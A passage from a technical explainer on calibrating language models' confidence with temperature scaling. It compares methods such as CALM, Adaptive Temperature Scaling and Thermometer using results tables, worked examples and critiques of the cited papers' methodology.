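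Tuned models are usually overconfident, so maximising entropy, which makes their predictions more even, should bring them closer to calibration. But entropy doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so the objective can't be used to tell when to stop. For example, when the researchers alternated between the two goals without the correction in one of the paper's comparisons, Mistral's ECE fell to 9.2%, but its accuracy fell to 25.8%, about what guessing among four options would give.

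The full method did better:

| Model | Original accuracy | Trained on Alpaca: ECE | Accuracy | Trained on similar questions: ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 66.8% | 10.5% | 64.5% | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 44.7% | 3.8% | 45.0% | 3.8% | 45.7% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59.7% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 8.6% | 62.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 25.3% | 60.9% |

CALM trained on Alpaca beat the temperature fitted on Alpaca for three of the four models, all but OLMo-2. The largest gain was on Mistral, but Mistral's accuracy fell by 8 points. A version with one multiplier and one shift for all tokens kept Mistral's accuracy at 59.9% but left its ECE at 31.4%, so the separate values for each token seem to cause both the calibration gain and the accuracy loss. On five other benchmarks, the Llama model's average accuracy also fell, from 72.8% to 67.0%.

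When the training and test questions were of the same kind, an ordinary temperature gave a lower ECE than CALM on all four models. But CALM raised accuracy there by 1 to 2.5 points, which a temperature can't do.

Some of the gains on Alpaca are also unstable. Over three training runs with different random seeds, Mistral's ECE averaged 14.9% with a standard deviation of 12.1 points, and Llama's averaged 11.0% with a standard deviation of 8.5. The results for Vicuna and OLMo-2 barely changed between runs.

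A more serious problem is how the researchers chose the learning rates. They tried several combinations for each model and kept the one with the lowest ECE, provided that accuracy stayed above 80% of its original level. The ECEs they list for the chosen combinations are identical to the test results, so they seem to have chosen them using labelled exam questions, perhaps even the test questions themselves. A developer with such labels could fit a temperature instead, which takes under a minute rather than about two hours on a data-centre GPU.

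The test on written answers is more encouraging. Confidence here is the share of a model's sampled answers that agree. When trained on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, CALM reduced the average calibration error from 8.5% to 6.7%, though it made OLMo-2's calibration very slightly worse.

### From one set of questions to another

Temperatures carry over better when the developer fits and uses them on answer options. Kadavath and colleagues' temperature of 2.5 worked fairly well even when He and colleagues used it on Llama-2-Chat 70B, a different company's model.

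In a newer example, Geuter and colleagues took the temperatures they had already fitted to recent models and applied them to a separately built test set of 2,352 questions. This raised the combined score for accuracy and calibration, out of 100, from 72.9 to 79.6 for the tuned Gemma 4 31B, from 65.4 to 75.4 for the 12B version, and from 59.0 to 63.6 for Qwen3.5-4B. Qwen3.6-27B gained less than a point.

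Even temperatures above 1 sometimes lowered scores. The score of Jev, a commercial decision model, fell from 80.1 to 78.8 with temperatures of 1.73 for multiple-choice questions and 2.37 for rating questions. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because accuracy on rating questions depends on the average predicted level, which a higher temperature pulls towards the middle of the scale. The score of Gemma 4 31B also fell, from 76.3 to 52.5, on 35 questions for which the true probability of each answer is known exactly.

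A model can be much more overconfident on one dataset than on another. Tan and colleagues found that the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, without scaling, had an ECE of 17% on TriviaQA and 53% on SQuAD, two sets of factual questions. Fitting a separate temperature on each dataset reduced these to 2% and 9%. A temperature that suited TriviaQA would probably leave much of the overconfidence on SQuAD uncorrected.

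### From English to other languages

Translation offers a cleaner test because the task can stay the same while the language changes. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) fitted temperatures on English data for two tasks and used them unchanged in twelve languages, including English. The tasks were sorting requests to a voice assistant into 60 types (MASSIVE) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI).

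For the general-purpose Qwen3.8-27B, the English temperature cut the ECE on MASSIVE from 13–20%, depending on the language, to 3–9%. It helped much less on XNLI, where the ECE fell from 13–35% to 12–30%.

The fitted temperatures differed more between tasks than these results might suggest. Qwen3.8-27B's was 0.65 on MASSIVE and 1.24 on XNLI, so using the MASSIVE temperature on XNLI would have made an overconfident model more confident. Yet the same 0.65 worked well on MASSIVE in other languages. A temperature below 1 can therefore be reused when the task and the method of computing confidence stay the same. Šuppa and Kopčan computed confidence from the average log-probability of each option's full text, so these temperatures wouldn't suit confidence computed from answer letters.

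Du and colleagues compared reusing a temperature fitted on 500 English questions with fitting new ones on 50 to 500 labelled questions in each of the 13 other languages. The table gives the average ECE in those languages, grouped by the model each decision model was built on.

| Built on | No scaling | English T | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (13 models) | 4.0% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
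| Qwen3.8 (8 models) | 4.6% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (2 models) | 4.8% | 13.6% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Combinations of models (2) | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

For the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 models, the temperature fitted on English worked as well as one fitted on 100 labelled questions in the target language. It worked better than one fitted on only 50, because the noise in that fit outweighed the advantage of using the target language. These combinations of model and language were already so well calibrated that only a fit on 500 labelled questions improved them.

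The two Qwen3.5 models did best with no scaling. Fitting a temperature on even 500 labels in the right language nearly doubled their ECE, another case in which lowering the NLL makes the ECE worse. A developer should therefore always compare a new temperature with $T = 1$ on labelled questions not used in the fit.

Averaged over all 25 models, the English temperature turned an overconfidence of 2.7 points into an underconfidence of 2.1. This is surprising because the models were more overconfident outside English on matched questions, so the English temperature should have been too low. The mix of tasks probably explains the result, since it changed along with the language: this comparison pools all the questions in each language, including local exams and other sets with no English version.

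These decision models have already been trained in a way that improves their calibration, so there is little left for a temperature to correct. In ordinary language models, calibration can differ far more between languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3 has an average ECE of 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. A temperature fitted in English would probably be close to 1 and leave most of the error in other languages uncorrected.

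Similar accuracy in two languages may be a better sign that a fitted temperature will carry over between them than how closely related they are. *Shared Doubt* (2026) studied a different tool, a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. The classifier's calibration carried over best between languages in which the language model had similar accuracy.

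### When to reuse, refit or leave the temperature at 1

Lamb and colleagues refit the temperature for every model and dataset. They compare this to transfer learning, in which developers adapt a pretrained model to each new domain, except that here only the model's uncertainty changes. That is the best policy when labels are available, but the results above suggest different choices when they are scarce:

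1. **With about 200 labelled questions or more from the new task, refit.** Set some aside for testing, and keep $T = 1$ if the new temperature doesn't improve on it.
2. **With 50 to 100, check the old temperature before replacing it.** Apply it and compare average confidence with accuracy. With 50 questions and an accuracy near 70%, the measured accuracy is uncertain by about 13 points either way. A larger gap than that is a good reason to refit, and a smaller one could be noise.
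3. **With no labels, reuse a temperature only for the same model, prompt format and kind of token.** Compute the average confidence on the new questions with and without it, estimate the likely accuracy from similar tasks, and choose whichever average is closer. If the base model is available, fitting to its probabilities is an alternative to guessing the accuracy.
4. **Otherwise, leave the temperature at 1.** This applies to temperatures fitted on general text and intended for answer letters, and to temperatures below 1 from a different task. It also applies when the model is likely to get nearly every question right, since there is then little overconfidence to remove and a lot of room to overcorrect.

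The estimate of accuracy in the third case can be rough. For the model in the worked example, reusing 2.31 is the better choice at any accuracy below 83%, so the developer doesn't need to know whether it is 55% or 75%.

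## Predicting a temperature for each token

A single temperature can give a model a perfect calibration score even though its confidence is wrong on every question. Suppose a model answers four-option questions, half about well-known facts and half about obscure ones. Its top logit is always 4.5 above each of the others, so its confidence is always 96.8%, but it gets 97% of the well-known facts right and only 50% of the obscure ones. A temperature of about 2.12 lowers every confidence to 73.5%, which matches the model's overall accuracy but is too low for the well-known facts and too high for the obscure ones.

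| | Well-known facts | Obscure facts | ECE, both groups | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 50% | | |
| Confidence at T = 1 | 96.8% | 96.8% | 23.3% | 1.23 |
| Confidence at T = 2.12 | 73.5% | 73.5% | 0% | 0.87 |
| Confidence at T = 0.98 and T = 4.10 | 97% | 50% | 0% | 0.71 |

The best single temperature is 2.12, which sets every confidence to 73.5%, the average accuracy. All the answers then fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But the model is 23.5 points underconfident on the well-known facts and 23.5 points overconfident on the obscure ones. Before scaling, the gaps were 0.2 and 46.8 points, which also average 23.5, so scaling has only moved about half of the error from the obscure facts to the well-known ones. The NLL falls because one large error adds more to it than two moderate ones, and a separate temperature for each group would lower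 it further.

No method that uses only the option logits can choose those separate temperatures, because the logits are the same in both groups. The hidden state may contain more information, because each option's logit is the dot product of the hidden state and one learned vector, so four logits capture at most four of the thousands of directions in which hidden states can differ. If the other directions indicate when a question is unfamiliar to the model, a small network can learn to predict a higher temperature for it. Otherwise, the network can do no better than predict 2.12 for every question.

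### Earlier temperatures that depend on the input

At first, researchers picked the informative signals by hand. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, tested six translation models and found that calibration was especially poor for the end-of-sentence token. When one English–German model predicted this token with 90% to 95% confidence, it was right only 60% of the time. Calibration was also usually worse when a model spread its attention over many words of the source sentence.

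They made two corrections. One lowers the end token's logit while the model has paid little attention to much of the source sentence. The other gives each possible next token $v$ its own temperature:

$$\frac{1}{T_v} = g(a)\,h(\ell_v)$$

Here $a$ is the entropy of the attention, $\ell_v$ is the token's log-probability, and $g$ and $h$ are tiny neural networks. Their outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the temperature is always above 1. For the one underconfident model, a Transformer, Kumar and Sarawagi added 1 to both outputs, which keeps the temperature below 1. The developer therefore has to know in advance whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

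Predicting a temperature for each token had the largest advantage over a single temperature on the Transformer. It reduced the model's calibration error from 2.9% to 1.7%, whereas a single temperature raised it to 5.4%. On the other five models, the two methods' calibration errors were within 0.3 points of each other.

Recalibrating the tokens also changed the translations, because the programs used beam search, which keeps several partial translations and compares their total probabilities. In an example from Kumar and Sarawagi, the correct output is "That's awesome". The model gives "That's" 60% and then "awesome" 60%, for a total of 36.0%. It gives "It's" 40% and then "ok" 91%, for a total of 36.4%, so beam search picks the wrong sentence. If calibration changes the first words' probabilities to 70% and 30%, the totals become 42% and 27%, and beam search picks the right sentence, although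 "That's" was the more probable first word in both cases. The method improved translation quality by up to 0.4 points on the standard BLEU scale, while a single temperature slightly lowered it for five of the six models.

In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) trained a network to find the signal for image classifiers. The network compresses the classifier's internal features into a short code and arranges the codes in one cluster per class. A second small network predicts the temperature from how well an image fits each cluster. They trained both networks on images that the classifier had not seen in training. The classifier is almost always right on its own training images, so using those would make the temperature fall towards zero, as it does when a calibration set contains no errors.

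For one network on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 5.8% without scaling, 3.8% with one temperature and 3.0% with a temperature for each image. The predicted temperatures were plausible, since they were mostly higher for animals than for vehicles and other objects, which are easier to classify. But when the same images had added noise, blur or other damage, the advantage almost disappeared, with an ECE of 12.2% against 12.3% for a single temperature. A predictor trained on clean images may not be able to identify which damaged images the classifier will get wrong.

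### How Adaptive Temperature Scaling works

Xie, Chen and colleagues brought the idea to preference-tuned language models in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*. Their method, Adaptive Temperature Scaling (ATS), has four steps:

1. The language model processes the prompt and response as usual, producing a hidden state and a set of logits at each position.
2. One added transformer layer, of the same kind as the layers in the model, takes the final hidden states as input. At each position it can use information from that position and earlier ones, but not from later ones.
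3. The layer outputs one number, $\tau_i$, for each position $i$.
4. The program multiplies all the logits at that position by $e^{\tau_i}$ and applies the softmax.

The temperature is therefore $T_i = e^{-\tau_i}$, which is always positive. A $\tau$ of 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a negative $\tau$ softens them and a positive one sharpens them. For example, a $\tau$ of −0.92 gives a temperature of 2.5. In the two-group example, the ideal values are 0.02 for the well-known facts and −1.41 for the obscure ones, while the best single value is −0.75. (Other papers often use $\tau$ for the temperature itself, in which case the direction is reversed.)

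ATS multiplies all the logits at a position by the same number, so the most probable next token stays the same. Kumar and Sarawagi's method doesn't guarantee this, because it gives each possible token its own temperature. But ATS can still change the ranking of whole responses, as in the translation example.

ATS takes much more computation to fit than a single temperature. Training the layer for Llama-2-7b-Chat took about six hours on one data-centre GPU. Using it increased the time for one pass through the model from 1.04 to 1.12 seconds. Xie and colleagues expect better code to shrink that difference, since the model already has 32 such layers.

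### The selective smoothing loss

The added layer trains on every token of a set of written responses. The loss at each position depends on whether the model's top token matches the reference token, the one that comes next in the response. If $q_v$ is the scaled probability of token $v$, $y$ is the reference token and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, then the loss at one position is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\log q_y & \text{if the top token is } y \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_v \log q_v & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

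When the model's top token matches the reference token, the target puts all the probability on that token, as usual. Otherwise, the target spreads the probability evenly over the entire vocabulary. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the mismatches get. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* calls this selective smoothing.

Xie and colleagues chose the even split as the target for mismatches because ordinary NLL can make a model more confident in a wrong token. This happens when the reference token is a close second, since lowering the temperature then raises the probability of both top tokens and lowers that of the rest. With the even split, a mismatch always pushes the temperature up.

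To see what confidence the loss favours, take a set of positions that the added layer can't tell apart, where the top token matches the reference with frequency $p$. The average loss is

$$-p(1-\alpha)\log q_{\text{top}} - \frac{(1-p)\,\alpha}{|V|}\sum_v \log q_v$$

This is a weighted sum of log-probabilities. If the layer could choose any distribution, the best one would make each probability proportional to its weight. The top token's weight is $p(1-\alpha)$ plus a share of the even split, which is negligible because it is divided by $|V|$. The weights sum to $p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha$, so

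$$q_{\text{top}} \approx \frac{p(1-\alpha)}{p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ this equals $p$, so a top token that is right 60% of the time gets a confidence of 60%. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the same token gets 50%. The loss multiplies the odds that the top token is right by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, so it favours overconfidence when $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and underconfidence when $\alpha$ is above 0.5.

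The layer controls only a temperature, so it can't reach this distribution exactly. Suppose the top answer letter's logit is 4.5 higher than those of three other letters and 20 higher than those of 100,000 irrelevant tokens. If that letter is right 70% of the time and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the loss is lowest at $T = 1.62$. The top letter then has 61% of the probability and the irrelevant tokens have 27%. But researchers usually measure multiple-choice confidence over the letters alone, which gives the top letter 84%. Compared with its 70% accuracy, the model is therefore underconfident over the whole vocabulary and overconfident over the letters at the same temperature.

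A more basic flaw is that the loss treats valid synonyms as errors. Suppose that in some context writers use "movie" 60% of the time and "film" 40%, and the model gives exactly those probabilities. Ordinary NLL would leave them unchanged. Selective smoothing counts every "film" as a mistake, and its ideal distribution spreads that 40% over the entire vocabulary, which makes "film" no more likely than a random token. The temperature therefore rises even though the model's probabilities were correct.

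The reference responses came from Alpaca GPT-4, a set of general instructions with GPT-4's answers. The layer therefore learns how predictable GPT-4's wording is, which only partly overlaps with how likely a statement is to be true. At test time, letter answers avoid the problem of synonyms, but the layer must apply what it learned from ordinary prose to exam questions.

### Results on models from 2023

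Xie and colleagues tested ATS on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, the models wrote out their answers, and each answer's confidence was the average of its token probabilities. For comparison, the researchers fitted a single temperature on the same Alpaca responses. The last column of the table gives the Brier score for assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy.

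| Model | Test | ECE, no scaling | ECE, one T | ECE, ATS | Brier, ATS | Brier, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | MMLU | 29.8% | 27.0% | 12.5% | 0.227 | 0.249 |
| | TriviaQA | 22.1% | 18.7% | 6.9% | 0.217 | 0.242 |
| | TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 49.2% | 19.7% | 0.264 | 0.218 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | MMLU | 22.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 0.211 | 0.249 |
| | TriviaQA | 15.0% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 0.200 | 0.218 |
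| | TruthfulQA | 48.4% | 44.3% | 19.2% | 0.267 | 0.233 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | MMLU | 14.1% | 9.3% | 5.0% | 0.190 | 0.245 |
| | TriviaQA | 27.2% | 26.9% | 25.4% | 0.303 | 0.250 |
| | TruthfulQA | 37.2% | 31.3% | 16.5% | 0.188 | 0.177 |

ATS had a lower ECE than the single temperature in all nine cases, often by a wide margin, without using any labels from the tests. It hardly helped Qwen on TriviaQA, where vector scaling had a very slightly lower ECE of 25.2%. In that case and on all three TruthfulQA tests, a constant confidence would have had a better Brier score. Choosing the right constant takes labels, but the confidences in these cases were still poor after ATS had removed much of the error.

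The single temperature was also a weak baseline, since filler in the Alpaca responses tends to pull it towards 1. ATS can avoid this by leaving predictions for filler unchanged and softening those for the tokens that matter. This would improve the ECE on MMLU even if the layer gave every answer letter the same high temperature, without distinguishing well-known facts from obscure ones.

For the 13-billion-parameter Llama on TriviaQA, ATS and the single temperature had nearly the same ECE, but the single temperature had the better Brier score, 0.185 against 0.200. When two sets of confidences are about equally well calibrated, the set with the worse Brier score usually separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Varying the temperature was supposed to improve that separation, but it seems to have made it worse in this case.

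### How much of the gain comes from varying the temperature?

For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, replacing selective smoothing with ordinary NLL raised the ECE of ATS from 12.5% to 22.6%. Label smoothing, which mixes a uniform distribution into the target at every position, gave an ECE of 14.9%.

Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature with ordinary NLL, and it had an ECE of 27.0%. Predicting a temperature for each token with the same loss lowered the ECE by only 4.4 points. Changing the loss to selective smoothing lowered it by another 10.1 points. Selective smoothing might have helped a single temperature just as much, since its even-split target pushes any temperature up, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

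The weight $\alpha$ also mattered. The table compares the measured ECE with the confidence the formula above predicts for a top token that is right 60% of the time.

| α | Predicted confidence for 60% accuracy | ECE on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 19.7% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 17.2% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 15.1% |
| 0.4 | 69% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 12.5% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 11.3% |

If the formula applied exactly, 0.5 would be the best choice. The ECE was still falling at 0.6, perhaps because confidence over the letters alone is higher than the formula predicts, as in the example with 100,000 irrelevant tokens. Xie and colleagues kept 0.5 because 0.6 worked less well on TriviaQA. Choosing $\alpha$ this way requires some labelled questions, which a developer could also use to fit an ordinary temperature on the task.

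The design of the added layer made the least difference. A linear function of the hidden state gave an ECE of 14.0%, a small neural network 13.2% and the full transformer layer 12.5%. The linear version has about 4,000 parameters and the transformer layer about 200 million, so the linear one is a good place to start.

### A retest on newer models

Lamb and colleagues retested ATS on three more recent tuned models. They fitted both the added layer and a single temperature on about 60,000 training questions from each dataset. They used 2,000 more questions to choose between ordinary NLL and selective smoothing, and another 2,000 for testing. To measure confidence, they sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. The errors below are ECEs computed with equal numbers of answers in each bin.

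| Model | Test | No scaling | One T | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 18.4% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| | Natural Questions | 35.6% | 5.7% | 14.9% |
| | SQuAD | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 30.8% | 8.0% | 20.4% |
| | Natural Questions | 48.7% | 15.5% | 31.5% |
| | SQuAD | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Ministral 8B | TriviaQA | 17.5% | 6.4% | 15.2% |

The single temperature was clearly better on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions that the models answered from memory. On SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, the models were already well calibrated and neither method helped.

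A single temperature also separated right answers from wrong ones better than ATS. Lamb and colleagues measured uncertainty as the entropy over groups of sampled answers, then calculated how often a wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a right one. For Qwen on SQuAD, the rate was 57% without scaling, 58% with ATS and 78% with a single temperature. A single temperature can change these rankings because the confidence is computed from newly sampled answers rather than one fixed set of logits.

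Lamb and colleagues blame overfitting to filler. As evidence, they report that ATS often reached almost zero training loss but did worse than the single temperature in testing. The near-zero loss supports part of this explanation, because a temperature can't change which token the model ranks first. Wherever that token is wrong, the reference token has a probability of at most one half, so its NLL is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The average loss can therefore approach zero only if the top token is right at nearly every position. Since these models got many of the questions wrong, most of the tokens in the training loss must have been easy ones. But Lamb and colleagues didn't report training the layer on answer tokens alone, which would have tested the explanation directly.

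The paper also reports that a fixed temperature of 0.5 reduced Qwen's calibration error on Natural Questions from 48.7% to 31.9%, which is hard to explain. The model answered only about a third of these questions correctly, so an error of 48.7% has to be mostly overconfidence, and a temperature below 1 should have made it worse. The stated value may be the inverse of the temperature. If so, the mistake wouldn't necessarily affect the fitted methods, but it makes an independent replication more desirable.

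Xie and colleagues trained ATS on general text, for developers who have no labels for their task, and it beat a single temperature fitted on the same text. When Lamb and colleagues gave both methods plenty of labelled questions from the task, the single temperature did better. A single temperature is therefore the better starting point for developers who have labels. ATS is worth testing when there are no labels, although a fit to the base model's probabilities takes less compute if the answers are letters. Averaging the predicted temperatures over a whole task is a compromise that can work better than using a separate one for each question.

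### Predicted temperatures for generating text

Most later work on token-level temperatures aims to improve the generated text rather than the confidence estimates. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) traces this work back to a 2020 method that learned a separate temperature for every vocabulary item in each context. By 2024, other methods were setting the temperature from the entropy of the next-token distribution or predicting it at each step.

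The newest systems closely resemble ATS. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) introduces AutoDeco, which adds small networks that use the current hidden state to predict the temperature and a cutoff for improbable tokens. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026), a small network outputs three numbers at each position. One sets the chance of changing the temperature, and the other two define a probability distribution from which the program draws the new value. Reinforcement learning trains this network to explore different solutions.

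*Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) uses a network that chooses among four temperature settings for each token. A version that used only the entropy of the next token scored about 72, no better than a fixed setting, while the full version scored above 80. Entropy alone was therefore a poor guide to when to raise the temperature. This fits the two-group example, where the model's probabilities can't distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't.

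These temperatures are unsuitable for recalibration, because the temperature that produces the most correct answers differs from the one that gives accurate confidence. In the worked example, the model's top answer is right 70% of the time and each of the three others 10% of the time. At the calibrated temperature of 2.31, an answer drawn at random is right $0.7 \times 0.7 + 3 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 52\%$ of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives its top answer and is right 70% of the time. Training that rewards only correct answers would therefore push the temperature towards zero, where the model's confidence is 100%.

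## Predicting a temperature for each task

A developer can also predict one temperature for a whole task, such as a set of law exam questions, without having the answers. Thermometer, a method from Shen and colleagues, learns to do this from many other tasks that have answers, and then needs only the new task's questions.

The developer can compute the model's average confidence at any temperature from the questions alone, but not its accuracy, so predicting a temperature is close to predicting accuracy. In the earlier worked example, where the top logit leads each rival by 4.5, a temperature of 2.31 corresponds to an accuracy of 70% and a temperature of 1.37 to 90%. Thermometer therefore has to learn how a model's hidden states differ between tasks the model does well and tasks it does badly.

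### A small network on the hidden state

The language model reads each question and computes a hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the answer letter. A small network takes this hidden state as input and outputs a temperature. For Llama-2-Chat 7B, the hidden state is a vector with 4,096 entries. Three parallel branches each reduce it to one number, and a final layer combines the three numbers into a value $u$. The softplus function, $\ln(1+e^u)$, then converts $u$ into a positive temperature. The network has about 6.3 million parameters, compared with about 200 million in the layer that ATS adds.

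If $\psi(h_i)$ is the network's output for question $i$, the temperature for a task with $n$ questions is the average:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi(h_i)$$

Suppose the developer has five questions from a new task. Each has four options, and the three lower-scoring options have equal logits.

| Question | u | Predicted T | Lead of top logit | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at the average T | Confidence at the question's own T |
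|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.13 | 6.0 | 99% | 81% | 85% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.58 | 3.0 | 87% | 54% | 52% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.87 | 4.5 | 97% | 69% | 79% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.31 | 5.0 | 98% | 73% | 74% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.95 | 2.0 | 71% | 44% | 40% |

The five predicted temperatures average 2.37, and Thermometer uses that value for all five questions and any later ones from the same task. Average confidence falls from 90% to 64%. Without the averaging, confidence would vary more between questions (last column), which helps only if the network can identify which questions the model is likely to get wrong.

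### How the training objective simplifies

Shen and colleagues derive the training loss from a probabilistic model in which each task $k$ has an unknown temperature $T_k$, drawn from a prior distribution. With the task's answers, one could work out which temperatures are plausible. The network has to approximate that distribution from the questions alone. It treats each question's output as a measurement of $T_k$ with the same fixed variance $\epsilon$. Multiplying $n$ such bell curves gives another bell curve:

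$$q(T_k) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \psi(h_i),\; \frac{\epsilon}{n}\right)$$

Training then maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the correct answers in the training tasks. For one task, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(\text{answers} \mid T_k)\bigr] - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

The KL term has two parts. One depends only on the width of $q$, which is fixed, so training can ignore it. The other is minus the expected log of the prior. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 100 questions, $q$ has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it is practically a single point at the average $\hat{T}_k$. Substituting that point turns the problem into minimising

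$$\sum_k \Bigl[-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid \hat{T}_k) - \lambda \log p(\hat{T}_k)\Bigr]$$

This loss is the usual NLL, except that the network supplies the temperature and there is an extra term at the end. One formula in the paper reverses the sign of that term, but the training algorithm uses the correct sign.

The prior is a Gamma distribution with its peak at 1, which expresses a weak belief that the model needs no correction. Its negative logarithm is $\tfrac{1}{4}(T - \ln T)$ plus a constant. This penalty grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero or infinity, but it changes slowly in between and is only 0.40 higher at a temperature of 4 than at 1. The weight $\lambda$ of 0.01 shrinks it further. Even so, removing the penalty made training unstable, while raising $\lambda$ to 1 increased the average ECE on MMLU from 7.8% to 10.1%.

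A narrow $q$ is little evidence that the prediction is reliable, because the width of $q$ depends only on the number of questions. It would be just as narrow if the network's outputs ranged from 1 to 6.

In practice, training has five steps:

1. Run the language model once on every labelled question and store the hidden states. Split each task's questions into a training part and a validation part.
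2. Pick one task at random and draw 128 of its training questions.
3. Predict a temperature for each question and average the predictions.
4. Divide the logits of all 128 questions by that average, compute the loss, and adjust the network's weights to reduce it.
5. Repeat from the second step, saving the network at intervals, and keep the saved version with the lowest validation loss.

Picking tasks at random gives small tasks as much influence as large ones.

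### How many unlabelled questions are enough

The average over a few questions may differ from the average over all the questions the task could contain. Shen and colleagues bound this difference with Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers. If the network's outputs lie between 0 and $C$ and have variance $V$, then with a probability of at least $1 - 2/n^2$ the difference is at most

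$$\frac{4C}{3}\cdot\frac{\ln n}{n} + 2\sqrt{\frac{V \ln n}{n}}$$

The published bound has $\sqrt{2}$ where this one has 2, because its proof leaves out a factor of 2 in the inequality. For outputs between 0 and 4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the bound is 0.37 for 100 questions and 0.09 for 1,000. Typical errors would be far smaller, about 0.03 for 100 questions.

The paper also converts this into a bound on the change in calibration error, assuming that the error changes smoothly with temperature. The usual binned ECE doesn't strictly satisfy that assumption, since it can jump when an answer moves from one bin to the next.

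Averaging over more questions reduces only the sampling error. If the network's predictions are biased for the whole task, their average will converge to the wrong temperature. Sampling error hardly mattered in the experiments. The average ECE on MMLU was 8.1% with the temperature estimated from one question, 7.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 128, and these differences are within the margins of error.

### Results on tasks left out of training

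Shen and colleagues tested Thermometer on the 57 subjects of MMLU by training it on 56 and predicting the temperature of the one left out, then repeating this for every subject. They compared it with a single temperature fitted on the same 56 subjects pooled together, which is the simplest way to use labels from other tasks. They also fitted a temperature on the left-out subject's own labels, as a target. These are the averages for Llama-2-Chat 7B:

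| Method | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 26.0% | 1.760 |
| One T pooled from the other 56 subjects | 11.9% | 1.253 |
| Thermometer | 7.8% | 1.220 |
| T fitted on the subject's own labels | 6.2% | 1.205 |

Thermometer reduced the ECE in every subject. But the pooled temperature had already achieved about 70% of the improvement possible with a subject's own labels, and Thermometer raised that to about 90%. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, because even a perfectly calibrated model answering 250 questions spread evenly over seven bins would have an ECE of 5% to 6% by chance.

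The advantage over pooling was less consistent in other tests. The researchers also tested on 23 tasks from BIG-bench and on MRQA, a collection of reading-comprehension datasets. For MRQA, they trained on six datasets and tested on six others, using the model's probability that its own written answer was correct as the confidence. They repeated the multiple-choice tests with FLAN-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters.

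| Average ECE | No scaling | Pooled T | Thermometer | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 26.0% | 11.9% | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 23.3% | 8.7% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, MRQA | 12.7% | 7.1% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 18.1% | 9.3% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 19.2% | 12.1% | 7.8% | 4.3% |

On MRQA, Thermometer beat the pooled temperature on only four of the six datasets. A method that reorders the options and averages the predictions did nearly as well as Thermometer, with an ECE of 6.7%, but it runs the model several times for each question. Thermometer slows the model by only about 0.5%.

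For Llama on BIG-bench, Thermometer and pooling were effectively tied. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the tasks, which range from unit conversion to recognising handwritten digits drawn with text characters. With FLAN-T5-XL, though, Thermometer had a lower ECE than pooling on 20 of the same 23 tasks, so variety can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps Llama's hidden states contain less information about its accuracy on these tasks, or its best temperatures vary less from task to task in ways the network can learn.

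### Transfer to larger models and other benchmarks

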